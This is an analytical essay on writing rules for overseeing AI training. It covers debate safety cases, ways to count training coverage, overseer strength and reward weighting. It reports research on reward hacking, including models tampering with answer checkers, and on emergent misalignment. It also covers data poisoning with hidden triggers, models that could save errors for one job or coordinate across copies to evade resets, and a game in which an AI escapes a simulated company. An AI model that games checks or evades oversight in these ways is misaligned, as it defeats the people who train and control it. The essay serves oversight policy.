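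Suppose a bad decision costs at most $100, the company retrains every 10 decisions, and ε′ is 1%. Leaving out constant factors, after 10,000 decisions the first term is $100,000 and the second is $10,000, so slow retraining is the larger worry. After a million decisions, each term is $1 million. After 100 million, the first is $10 million and the second is $100 million. More frequent updates shrink only the first term, so they can't make up for a poor judge over a long period of use.

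The fourth claim then requires an estimate of *Z*, which Buhl and colleagues define as the smallest number of bad actions that would add up to unacceptable harm. They estimate it by working through how an attack might go. The rule must also state the period over which the error rate applies. Suppose a research job takes 2,000 actions, ε is 0.1%, and sabotage would take 20 bad actions. The model makes two errors per job on average, but over a hundred jobs the same rate allows 200, and a model that saved them all for one job would have ten times what it needed. Resets between jobs are meant to stop errors in separate jobs from adding up, though Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that a system might interfere with the resets or coordinate with its other copies without communicating.

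All of this describes an isolated research assistant that is asked no questions involving value judgements. Buhl and colleagues say that claims three and four don't hold where a few errors can do great harm. A drafter who wants debate for a model sold to the public therefore needs a new argument about what that model could do before relying on those claims. Developers also have a commercial reason to use models outside the original setting. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a safety case that covers only AI development, which would not permit the same system to run a pharmaceutical company, however lucrative that might be.

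### Which claims each pattern breaks

The table applies the four claims to Northmoor's three shortcuts. It assumes that Northmoor keeps the same judge and the same share of debates when the model is in use as in training, and that the stage-limited version holds no debates after its third week.

| Claim | What to measure | Nominal (tiny judge) | Partial (2% of prompts) | Stage-limited (first three weeks) |
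|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Near equilibrium | Gains from further training; matches between saved versions | May seem to hold, because learning also levels off when the model has mastered fooling the judge | Fails, because the ordinary judge sets the reward for the other 98% | May hold in week three, then lapses |
| 2. Errors at most ε′ | Judge's errors on questions with known answers, throughout the run | Fails | May be true of debate, but this model mostly learned another game | May be true of debate, but no longer describes this model |
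| 3. No drift above ε | Share of actions debated in use; time between updates | Fails, because updates keep teaching the judge's mistakes | Fails, because most actions escape debate | Fails, because debate has stopped |
| 4. Setting tolerates ε | Worst cost of one decision; number of bad actions needed for harm | Unsupported, because the true error rate is unknown | Unsupported, for the same reason | Unsupported, for the same reason |

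Nominal application is the hardest to detect because a developer can debate every prompt, show a flat learning curve and update the model every hour, and only the judge's error rate will reveal the problem. The first claim would also fail if Northmoor used a good judge but let the verdict count for only a hundredth of the reward, because the model would be learning to satisfy whatever determined the rest.

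Partial application sometimes does less harm than the table suggests. If Northmoor debated 2% of its prompts and threw the other 98% away, it would have a shorter debate run, and the first claim would depend on whether 200,000 debates were enough for learning to level off. The claim fails in Northmoor's case because a different judge, with different weaknesses, rewards the remaining episodes. A coverage figure, whatever its unit, is therefore of little use unless the rule also specifies what happens in the uncovered episodes.

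Even if Northmoor debated every prompt until release, with an excellent judge, it would lack the third claim if it then stopped.

### Written principles and a prohibition

The same exercise works for other kinds of requirement, though there is less evidence to draw on. For example, a rule might require an AI model to score answers against written principles. This makes the model being trained safer only if the principles cover the situations it will meet, the judge applies them as intended, and the judge keeps doing so as the model learns to get higher scores. Kenton and colleagues' run without a critic shows that the last condition can fail, and it failed even sooner with a weaker judge. Showing the judge two answers and asking which was better made the problem worse. A developer could test for this by having people apply the principles to answers from the start, middle and end of the training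 run and comparing their verdicts with the judge's.

Some principles are easier to test than others. Irving describes Anthropic's approach as mostly an explanation of good character with a few hard rules, and OpenAI's as a much larger set of rules. People can usually agree on whether an answer broke a hard rule, but they will disagree more about whether it showed good character. An inspector testing for character would therefore need a larger sample and would learn less from it.

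Nominal application would again mean a judge who lets nearly everything through. Irving gives a real example of partial application from Sparrow, a DeepMind model of about 2022 that mainly answered factual questions and had learned fairly well to avoid racist statements. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote horrible racist poems. The training had covered factual questions well, but the principle didn't carry over to poetry. A stage-limited version would apply the principles first and then train the model for months on, say, coding tasks that reward only working code.

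A prohibition such as "do not reward or penalise the chain of thought" is meant to keep the model's written reasoning useful as evidence of what the model is doing. If the reward depends on the reasoning's content, the model can learn to write reasoning that scores well without changing its behaviour. The check is therefore whether that content affects the reward, directly or through a judge who has read it.

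This purpose is narrower than the wording of the ban. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, neither the judge nor the opponent could see a player's private reasoning, but a player that failed to produce its reasoning in a valid format received −1 in place of its whole reward. Under a literal reading of the ban, this penalises the chain of thought. The penalty probably does little damage to the ban's purpose, because it doesn't depend on what the reasoning says. A drafter who had worked out the purpose first would write an exception for format.

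Coverage also works differently for a ban. If a developer leaves the reasoning alone in 98% of ten million episodes, the other 200,000 could each still teach the model what its reasoning should look like. Compliance is stage-limited when a developer observes the ban in its main run but breaks it in a short later one. It is nominal when the judge never sees the reasoning but does see a summary of it.

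### When the argument is weak or missing

Debate has one of the more fully developed arguments of this kind, but Buhl and colleagues still conclude that it "is not strong with current techniques". In their diagram of the argument, they leave blank the evidence for stability and the evidence that exploration hacking is the main way training could go wrong. Irving was no more confident a year later, when he told 80,000 Hours, "None of the methods people are applying definitely work at scale." He expects obfuscated arguments to also threaten AI feedback guided by written principles once people can no longer reliably supervise the models.

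Resolution, a research nonprofit that Irving co-founded in 2026, works on what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are assurances that a training method will reduce the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level, given enough training and data. Resolution says these guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks. It hopes to prove them under certain assumptions and move real training closer to those assumptions, rather than prove them for neural networks. It also says that debate is useless if the safe equilibria exist but practical training can't reach them, which is the gap in the first claim.

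*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier developer using methods like debate in production, so experience can't yet substitute for theory. A developer's own safety case may not be a sound source of conditions either. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that the case did not make clear which decisions it was meant to support and relied on weak assumptions about how well human oversight works. If a rule takes its conditions from a document like that, an inspector may carefully verify the wrong things. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could confirm that a developer followed its safety case, but add that someone still has to make the safety case good.

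Many methods have no safety case. For these, a drafter can instead require the conditions under which the method has worked in experiments. For debate, that would mean a critic that learns during the run, a limit on the length of its attacks, and enough training for both players' performance to level off. This is a reasonable basis for a threshold, provided the rule states that it rests on experimental results and not on a safety case. Kenton and colleagues say that judges may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive reasoning on subjective questions than in mathematics.

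## Measuring how much of the training was overseen

Nobody can check a requirement to use debate on 90% of training until the drafter decides what to count. Northmoor could count the prompts it used, the episodes it ran, the tokens its model wrote, the computing power it used, or the updates it made to the model's weights (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts). Depending on which it counts, the share of the same run that used debate can be anything from almost 0% to almost 100%.

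### One run counted five ways

Suppose Northmoor trains a new model for 1,000,000 episodes. It uses debate to oversee 920,000 of them and an ordinary AI judge for the other 80,000, in which the model operates a computer by clicking and typing in everyday software. Coverage by episodes is 92%.

Computer-use episodes tend to be long, though. If each is ten times as long as an ordinary episode, the 80,000 contain as many tokens as 800,000 ordinary ones, and coverage by tokens is 920,000 divided by 1,720,000, or about 53%. Coverage within computer use is zero, and computer use is probably the riskiest thing this model learns to do, because its mistakes and tricks there affect real files and accounts.

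The other units need a few more assumptions, all invented for this example.

| Unit | Coverage | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 98% | Northmoor's model attempts each ordinary prompt 8 times and each computer-use prompt 32 times |
| Episodes | 92% | None |
| Tokens | 53% | Computer-use episodes are ten times as long |
| Compute | 37% | As for tokens, and each token in a long episode takes twice as much computing |
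| Weight updates with at least one debated episode | Almost 100% | Each update uses 64 episodes drawn at random |
| Weight updates with only debated episodes | 0.5% | The same |

Counting prompts makes it easiest to exaggerate how much of the training was overseen. In reinforcement learning, a model usually attempts each prompt several times, and a developer could call the prompt covered after overseeing only one attempt. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a legitimate training method in which the model writes sixteen responses to each prompt and a rater compares two of them. The rater covers every prompt in the batch but only an eighth of the responses.

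Episodes are easy to log and are a natural unit for a method that supplies rewards. But counting them gives a three-line answer the same weight as a day of agent work.

Counting tokens corrects for length, but the rule has to specify whose tokens count, because debate itself produces a lot of text. If the critic and judge together write as much as the solver, and Northmoor counts their words as overseen training, its coverage rises from 53% to 70% without any additional debates. The problem is worse with compute, because a large judge can use more of it than the model being trained, and counting that compute would make coverage look higher.

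Counting weight updates comes closest to measuring what a drafter cares about, because only they change the model. But as the table shows, the result depends almost entirely on how the rule treats updates that mix debated and undebated episodes, and most updates in this run are mixed. It would be better to count only the episodes that contributed to an update. Many training algorithms compare several attempts at the same prompt, and when every attempt earns the same reward, those attempts contribute nothing. If every episode counted, Northmoor could raise its coverage without changing the model by holding thousands of debates on prompts the model always gets right.

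For most rules, then, it makes sense to count the episodes that contributed to an update, and to report both the number of episodes and the number of tokens the model in training wrote in them.

### What compute accounting can teach

Regulators already face a similar problem with laws that apply only above a certain amount of computing. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for counting cost and compute in a way that developers can't easily game. The principles are meant for cases where developers want a total to look small. A developer under a coverage rule wants the overseen part to look large and the rest to look small, so most of the principles still apply, but one backfires.

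The most important principle is to count everything that went into making the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose reported direct cost of under $6 million left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that served as its teacher. Northmoor could similarly report 100% coverage by training a teacher model without debate, training the model it means to release on the teacher's answers, and then debating every episode of a short final run. The student may have picked up whatever the teacher learned from fooling its judge, so the count has to include the teacher's training.

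Casper and colleagues want developers to count abandoned runs, and they criticise guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for leaving them out. Under a coverage rule, however, counting these runs would let Northmoor inflate its overseen total by running cheap, fully debated experiments and discarding the resulting models. A coverage count should include only runs whose weights or outputs went into the released model.

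Developers don't have to count work that others did and released openly, and a coverage rule needs the same exemption, because Northmoor can't oversee training that somebody else has already finished. But Casper and colleagues suggest not exempting anything the same developer released recently, for example in the previous six months. Otherwise Northmoor could publish its own half-trained model and start counting from there. They would also let developers leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, but would require a justification that an auditor can check, because companies sometimes present ordinary capability work as safety work.

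Two more principles useful to an inspector are separate thresholds for cost and compute, and an itemised report that explains every estimate and exemption. The thresholds need to be separate because a developer can trade cost against compute by using more human-written or more machine-generated data. Coverage by episodes can also differ from coverage by tokens. Northmoor could raise its coverage by episodes by splitting easy, debated tasks into many short ones, but its coverage by tokens would hardly change. A rule with a minimum in both units would catch this.

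### When a small share is enough

There is a reasonable argument that a little oversight can be enough, although the discussion so far assumes that more coverage is better. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field, described scalable oversight partly as a problem of occasional reward, in which the agent sees its true reward on only a small fraction of episodes but is judged on its performance across all of them. The agent could ignore the other episodes and learn slowly. Ideally, it would learn which easily obtained signals predict the true reward and when to trust them.

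The running example is a cleaning robot whose real reward is a person's detailed inspection. The robot might learn that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the inspection result fairly well, and later that checking for visible dirt is an easier way to predict it. It would also have a reason not to sweep the mess under the rug, because the user's momentary pleasure would then no longer predict the inspection result. The agenda's first proposed experiment was to give an agent its reward on a random 10% of episodes in simple control tasks and see whether it learned nearly as fast as with reward on every episode.

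The work with human preferences a year later went well below 10%. On simulated robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched training on the true reward with 700 human comparisons. For Atari games they used 5,500, with more mixed results. More recently, Asghari and colleagues used fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the results a standard method got from 200,000, partly by asking about pairs of answers on which their reward model was unsure. They used a model with nine billion parameters. Another AI model stood in for the human raters and also scored the final results, so the experiment measured how quickly a model learns a judge's preferences but couldn't show whether it also learns the judge's mistakes.

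In both cases, the raters' judgements influenced far more of the training than the raters judged themselves. Direct coverage is the share of training in which the overseer judged the episode itself. Indirect coverage is the share scored by a reward model that learned from the overseer's judgements. The Northmoor that debated 2% of its prompts had direct coverage of 2% and no indirect coverage. If it had trained a reward model on its debate verdicts and used that model to score the rest, its indirect coverage would have been 98%, and the run would have been much better with hardly any more debating.

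How much better depends on how hard the training pushes against the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study how much real improvement a given number of comparisons can support. They find that it grows roughly in proportion to

√(min{log *M*, *K*})

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point. While *K* is the smaller quantity, further training helps. Once *K* passes log *M*, the comparisons have nothing more to teach, and further training risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Logarithms grow slowly. Ignoring constants, going from 20,000 comparisons to 200,000 raises the ceiling by only about 11%. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with reward models of up to four billion parameters and a 70-billion-parameter model supplying the "true"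 preferences.

A percentage is therefore the wrong kind of threshold for a drafter to set for indirect coverage. Doubling the number of episodes scored by the same reward model would leave the percentage unchanged but optimise the model much harder against the same judgements. The rule should require new judgements as the model changes. Aouad and colleagues assume that the pairs to compare are picked without any knowledge of which answers are good, so choosing them during training, as Asghari and colleagues did, may work better than the formula suggests.

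The timing of oversight also matters. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the agents performed poorly and sometimes behaved bizarrely. In the game Pong, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same rally endlessly.

A developer can reasonably claim indirect coverage if the required overseer's judgements trained the reward model, continued throughout the run, and came from every kind of task that the reward model scored. Northmoor's 92% run would fail the last condition even with an excellent reward model, because no debate involved a computer-use episode.

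### When a small remainder matters

What a model learns in even eight per cent of its training may affect how it behaves elsewhere. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user, and found that the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to worse behaviour in other settings.

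Anthropic reported later that year that cheating could have a similar effect. Models that learned to exploit the scoring of coding tasks in the company's production training behaved in misaligned ways on unrelated tests. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce this at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. They trained the models on programming problems whose scoring had three known loopholes. When the prompt described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to use them in most runs.

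The wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In a variant that taught the models about the loopholes through invented documents, one run of the smallest model gave misaligned responses in 65% of trials on a test about framing a colleague, and a second run did so in 39%. In the original variant, the largest model barely got worse. The models could cheat on every task in these runs, so a drafter can't tell from them how small a share of such tasks would be enough to cause wider misbehaviour. The results do suggest that an unsupervised coding run can cause problems outside coding.

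#### Share or number?

Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data, has examined how few examples are needed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted documents that taught them to write gibberish after a certain phrase. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest model saw more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of its tokens. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

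If the number of uncovered episodes matters more than their share, high percentages are less reassuring in long runs. Coverage of 99% in a run of ten million episodes leaves 100,000 uncovered. That is 400 times the number of documents Souly and colleagues needed, but the comparison overstates the risk because all of their documents were attacks, while most uncovered episodes probably reward decent work. It is fairer to count only the uncovered episodes in which the model cheated and was rewarded for it. If the ordinary judge rewards a cheat in 1% of Northmoor's 80,000 computer-use episodes, there are 800 such episodes. Souly and colleagues also found that further clean training slowly weakened the effect, and they didn't test whether it would survive the usual safety training.

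In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied a case closer to that of a developer who overlooks something. They gave models an arithmetic puzzle and let them edit the program that checked the answer. They first fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, keeping only those that passed the check. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, had passed by tampering with it. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning, using the same check to supply the reward.

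Without the fine-tuning, two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. After it, two models that had previously stayed honest ended up cheating more than 96% of the time, although a Llama model of similar size never learned to cheat. A developer could truthfully have described the fine-tuning data as nearly 99% clean. The damage came from a few bad examples followed by long training that rewarded the same trick. Northmoor's computer-use episodes would also provide that kind of training if its judge consistently missed a trick.

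Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of bad examples in a set of 2,000. With 5%, two small models cheated at final rates of about 19% and 40%, compared with 45–52% when the share was 10% or 20%. A third model reached about 80% at every share, though more slowly at 5%. Khalifa and colleagues contrast these results with the finding that a fixed number is enough. But in a set of fixed size, the number of bad examples rises with the share, here from 100 to 400. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of number and share, so a cautious rule would limit both.

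#### Clean tests and hidden triggers

Other experiments mix good and bad examples in different proportions, and there is no agreed safe level. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes tests with sets of 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code, 75% of the answers had to be insecure. An internal signal associated with the misaligned behaviour became active when 5% of the examples were bad, a level at which the tests found no misbehaviour.

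In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that adding 1% bad medical data to ordinary fine-tuning data reduced one small model's honesty score by 25% and another's by 8%. On a different benchmark, however, the second model was less deceptive with 5% bad data than with none, so the 1% figure is an unreliable basis for a threshold.

The more useful finding for a drafter is that misbehaviour can be rare on standard test questions and still appear when the prompt changes. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. On standard test questions, the models gave few misaligned answers at almost every mixture, and at most about 2% even with 90% insecure code. With only 20% insecure code in training, however, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22% of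 the time and GPT-4.1 31% when the same questions included an instruction to format the answer as Python code. Some misalignment appeared even at 5%.

GPT-4o showed the same pattern after training on a set of recipes in which one in five was a fish dish with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model behaved normally when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was on a fishing trip instead.

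Oversight in Northmoor's run also leaves out one recognisable kind of work, operating a computer. Any bad behaviour the model learns there may appear mainly when it is doing that work, so ordinary chat tests could miss it, and an overall percentage of training overseen would not reveal it either.

Adding good data can even make a model behave worse. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model trained on those lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 similar lists to the training data, written for other users without the German instruction, the trained copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

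Their explanation is that the bad examples alone leave it unclear whether the German goes with the task or with the name. The clean lists share the task but not the name, so the model attaches the German to Michael. They express this in a simple formula for *L*, the fraction of the trait that the model shows when the name is present:

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ is the number of bad examples, *n*꜀ is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how closely the clean examples resemble the bad ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* reflect how strongly the model resists learning from the task and from the name. With the paper's illustrative values (50 and 1,500), 5,000 bad examples alone give an *L* of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3%.

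The effect also appeared with cheating. The researchers trained a model on examples of gaming a test, each with an instruction that the model's only goal was to pass the grading script. When trained only on these examples, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of questions under that instruction. The figure rose to 15.7% when four-fifths of the examples were honest answers under a normal instruction, but under the normal instruction the model behaved about as well as before training. The effect disappeared when unrelated maths problems replaced the honest answers.

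An inspector who examines the uncovered episodes separately, or trains a small test model on them alone, could therefore find them harmless when they are harmful in the full mixture. The pattern of the gaps also matters, because the clean data did most damage when it closely resembled the bad data. Northmoor might do itself more harm by debating most computer-use episodes but always skipping those with one brand of spreadsheet than by skipping episodes at random. A developer that leaves out part of a domain should choose which episodes to skip at random, and nothing in the prompt should reveal which ones it chose.

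#### How far the results carry

None of these experiments varied the share of episodes overseen by debate or any other method. Most used supervised fine-tuning on examples that researchers had made bad on purpose. Clarke and colleagues worked mainly with two small models and a lightweight form of fine-tuning, and haven't tested larger models.

A reassuring result from a small model may mean little for a frontier model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained twelve open models on insecure code and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, which had 235 and 671 billion parameters. The misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had learned most of the task, and stopping early avoided it in many cases, but a developer in the middle of a long reinforcement learning run has little reason to stop early.

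Some of the results may also be less reliable than they look. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but the good and bad answers differed in length, and most of the rapid improvement disappeared once the lengths were matched. Percentages from this literature are a poor source of thresholds, and a drafter who copied "5%" from one of these papers would be claiming more precision than anyone has. The evidence does support distrusting gaps that fall entirely in one kind of task.

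### A minimum for each risk domain

A practical rule would set one minimum for the whole run and another for each risk domain, meaning a kind of work in which a badly trained model could do serious harm. Suppose, for illustration, that the rule requires direct coverage of at least 90% overall, by both episodes and tokens, and at least 80% in each risk domain. Northmoor's run meets the overall minimum by episodes (92%) but not by tokens (53%), and it misses the domain minimum in computer use (0%). To comply, Northmoor would have to use debate on 64,000 of the 80,000 computer-use episodes, chosen at random. This would raise coverage to 80% in computer use, and to 98% by episodes and 91% by tokens overall.

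The drafter has to name the domains, because a developer could otherwise define them to suit itself. If Northmoor could define a single domain called "agent tasks", it could combine the 80,000 computer-use episodes with 320,000 debated coding episodes and report 80% coverage, even though none of the computer-use episodes were debated. An episode that belongs to two domains should count in both.

Some exclusions will still be necessary. Arithmetic with an answer key doesn't need a debate, and some episodes may be too long to debate in full. For each exclusion, the developer should list the number of episodes and tokens, what supplied the reward instead, how it chose the episodes, and why it left them out. Excluded episodes should stay in the total so that readers can see coverage with and without them. The developer should report indirect coverage in a separate column, next to the number of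 fresh judgements from each domain. If Northmoor had filled in such a list, its entry for computer use would have shown 80,000 episodes, 47% of all tokens, scored by an ordinary AI judge.

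## Measuring how strong the oversight was

Suppose Northmoor fixes the gap in computer use and runs debates on 98% of its million episodes. Its coverage report would look the same whether the debates changed the model a great deal or hardly at all. To tell the difference, an inspector has to measure strength, which is both how reliable the overseer is and how much weight its verdict carries.

### Settings that weaken a method while it still runs

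A developer can weaken debate, or most other oversight methods, without skipping a single episode.

| Setting | A weak choice | What an inspector should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's ability | A judge that can't follow the model's work | Judge's error rate on the model's current work |
| Effort per judgement | No reasoning, a very short reply, or a few seconds of a person's time | Tokens or minutes per verdict |
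| Number of votes | One noisy vote, or many votes that share the same mistakes | Votes per verdict, and how often they are wrong together |
| Rounds of debate | No rebuttal where the judge needs one | Error rate with and without a rebuttal |
| Flagging score | A cut-off so high that the overseer flags almost nothing | Catches and false alarms at the cut-off in use |
| Weight of the verdict | A small fraction of the task reward | The reward formula and the spread of each part |

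These settings interact, so a rule that set a minimum for each would often waste money. For example, when Kenton and colleagues used a weakened judge, adding a rebuttal brought the solver's accuracy almost back to its level with the normal judge and no rebuttal.

The best format can also depend on how strong the judge is. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested an alternative to debate in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. For one pair of models, this method beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judges, but did worse by 2.8% and 3.7% with stronger ones.

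Extra votes can help less than their number suggests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, reports that nine frontier models acting as judges are equivalent to only about two independent votes, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Sampling one judge eight times, as Kenton and colleagues did, reduces the effect of its random errors but can't remove a bias that affects every vote.

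### Catches and false alarms

The flagging score, the cut-off above which an episode is penalised, is the easiest setting to weaken unnoticed. Suppose Northmoor's judge gives every episode a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Raising the cut-off from 50 to 90 reduces the share of good episodes penalised from 10% to 1%, but it also reduces the share of bad episodes penalised from 80% to 15%. Northmoor could truthfully announce that it had reduced false alarms by nine-tenths without mentioning that it now penalised far fewer bad episodes.

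A simple measure that takes both errors into account is Youden's index, *J*:

*J* = share of bad work penalised − share of good work penalised

A perfect overseer scores 1, and one that penalises at random scores 0. Northmoor's judge scores 0.70 at the lower cut-off and 0.14 at the higher one. An overseer that objects to nearly everything also gets a low score on the index. For example, a cut-off of 5 would score only 0.09 if it penalised 99% of bad work and 90% of good work.

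*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analysed how this number, *J*, affects a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same prompt. In the paper's theory, the model improves if *J* is above zero and gets worse if it is below, and the size of *J* affects only how fast this happens. Experiments with a small model writing Python code also showed the change from improving to getting worse at zero.

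Real training runs have a budget, so speed matters too. Gupta and Joshi report that at a *J* of 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when the checker mostly erred by rejecting good programs and 14.6 when it mostly erred by approving bad ones, compared with 20.8 with a clean checker. A rule should therefore require the two error rates as well as *J*, and be stricter about wrongly approved work than wrongly rejected work.

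The theory assumes that errors are random, which is a poor assumption for a judge that a model can learn to exploit. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers deliberately made a checker approve any answer containing a certain word. Accuracy fell from 85.6% with a sound checker to 0.6% with the flawed one. If only one in a hundred wrong answers had contained the word before training, and the checker made no other mistakes, its *J* would have been 0.99, and an inspector who measured *J* only at that point would have passed it.

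### How much the verdict counts

An excellent overseer has little effect if the developer barely counts its verdict. Suppose a developer calculates the reward as

reward = task reward + *w* × oversight reward

where *w* is the weight on the overseer's verdict. Suppose also that the two parts are uncorrelated and vary equally from one attempt to the next. Variance is a standard measure of how much something varies, and here oversight supplies *w*² / (1 + *w*²) of the reward's variance. At *w* = 0.05 that is about 0.25%, and at *w* = 1 it is half.

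The figure of 0.25% makes oversight look weaker than it is. In this kind of training, an attempt's influence depends on how far its reward lies above or below the average for its prompt:

(task reward − its average) + *w* × (oversight reward − its average)

Oversight's effect on the model therefore grows with *w*, not *w*². *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO, a widely used algorithm, then divides the whole sum by the spread of the total reward, which leaves the balance between the parts unchanged.

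| Weight *w* | Oversight's share of reward variance | Oversight's pull compared with the task's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25% | 1/20 |
| 0.25 | 5.9% | 1/4 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 1/2 |
| 1 | 50% | Equal |

A rule should specify the relative pull, which is *w* times the standard deviation of the oversight reward, divided by the standard deviation of the task reward. If the rule specified only *w*, Northmoor could set it to 1 and have the judge score bad work 0.50 and good work 0.55. If the task reward runs from 0 to 1, that has about the same effect as a weight of 0.05 on a judge that uses the full range.

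A different problem with variance share is that when the two rewards are correlated, part of the variance belongs to both. With a correlation of 0.5 and an oversight weight of 0.05, this shared part is twenty times as large as the part due to oversight alone, and a developer could credit all of it to oversight.

The inspector should measure relative pull on prompts where some attempts succeed at the task and others fail. If every attempt at a prompt succeeds, the task reward is the same for all of them, and GRPO's division cancels *w*. The oversight verdict alone then determines which attempts are reinforced, even at a weight of 0.05. Northmoor could include thousands of such prompts in an average and report strong oversight, even though the verdict had little effect where the task reward conflicted with it.

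#### What weight would deter cheating

Suppose that cheating raises the model's chance of passing a task from 40% to 100%, which adds 0.6 to its average task reward. Northmoor's judge, at the cut-off of 50, penalises 80% of cheats and 10% of honest attempts. If approval earns *w* and a penalty earns nothing, cheating lowers the average oversight reward by 0.7*w*. Honest work therefore earns more in total only if *w* is above about 0.86. If *w* is 0.05, even a perfect judge couldn't deter the cheating, because the most the model could lose is 0.05.

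Coverage also affects this calculation. If Northmoor used debate on a random 60% of episodes and gave the rest no oversight reward, the weight would have to exceed 1.43.

Alternatively, Northmoor could give the task reward only when the overseer approves. With the same judge, the reward would average 0.20 for cheating and 0.36 for honest work, and Northmoor would not need to choose a weight. But any trick that fools the judge would receive the full reward, so this design depends heavily on the judge.

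Some evidence suggests that conditions of this kind work more predictably than weights. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics, rewarding it for correct answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often the model exceeded the limit on difficult competition problems, and only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect. Their explanation is that keeping answers short is much easier than getting them right, so the model learned to keep them short at almost any weight. When they gave the length reward only for correct answers, lowering its weight had a steadier effect.

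A low weight can also be harmless. In one of Hu and colleagues' experiments, checking a program's syntax has a weight of 0.05, but a program that fails this check can't earn the 0.25 for running or the 0.60 for passing every test. An inspector therefore needs the whole reward formula. For important cases, the inspector could also ask the developer to train a short branch of the run with the oversight reward switched off. If the resulting model behaves like the original, the oversight was probably nominal, whatever its weight.

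### How far behind the model an overseer can fall

Oversight generally gets harder as the model becomes more capable than its overseer, but how much harder depends on the task. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models of different abilities play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to prevent that. They rated general ability on the Elo scale from chess, where a player with a 400-point lead wins about ten games in eleven. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed when the model was 400 points ahead of its overseer.

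| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help find the one hidden killer among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate's lead is misleading because a judge who picked at random would be right half the time, so 51.7% is barely better than guessing. Random play almost never wins the other games. The figures also favor the overseer because Engels and colleagues assume the best number of intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. They extrapolate from lines fitted to the game results, and the models were playing roles assigned in a prompt. Success generally fell further as the gap between the overseer and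 the model it oversaw grew.

In the main debate test, greater capability helped judges but not debaters. In Backdoor Code, it helped attackers a good deal, mainly because more of their hidden flaws worked, but helped overseers little. A drafter therefore can't set one permitted capability gap between the two sides for every kind of work.

Earlier results on debate were mixed. According to Elasky and colleagues, Kenton and others found in 2024 that debate gave weak judges little or no help when the judges could see the same information as the debaters. Elasky and colleagues' own experiments suggest that debate helps less when the judge is nearly as capable as the debater. In one pairing, the judge alone could solve 12.5% of the logic puzzles and the debater 62.5%, and debate improved the judge's verdicts by 14 points. In another, the judge solved 59% of coding problems and the debater 68%,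 and debate made no significant difference.

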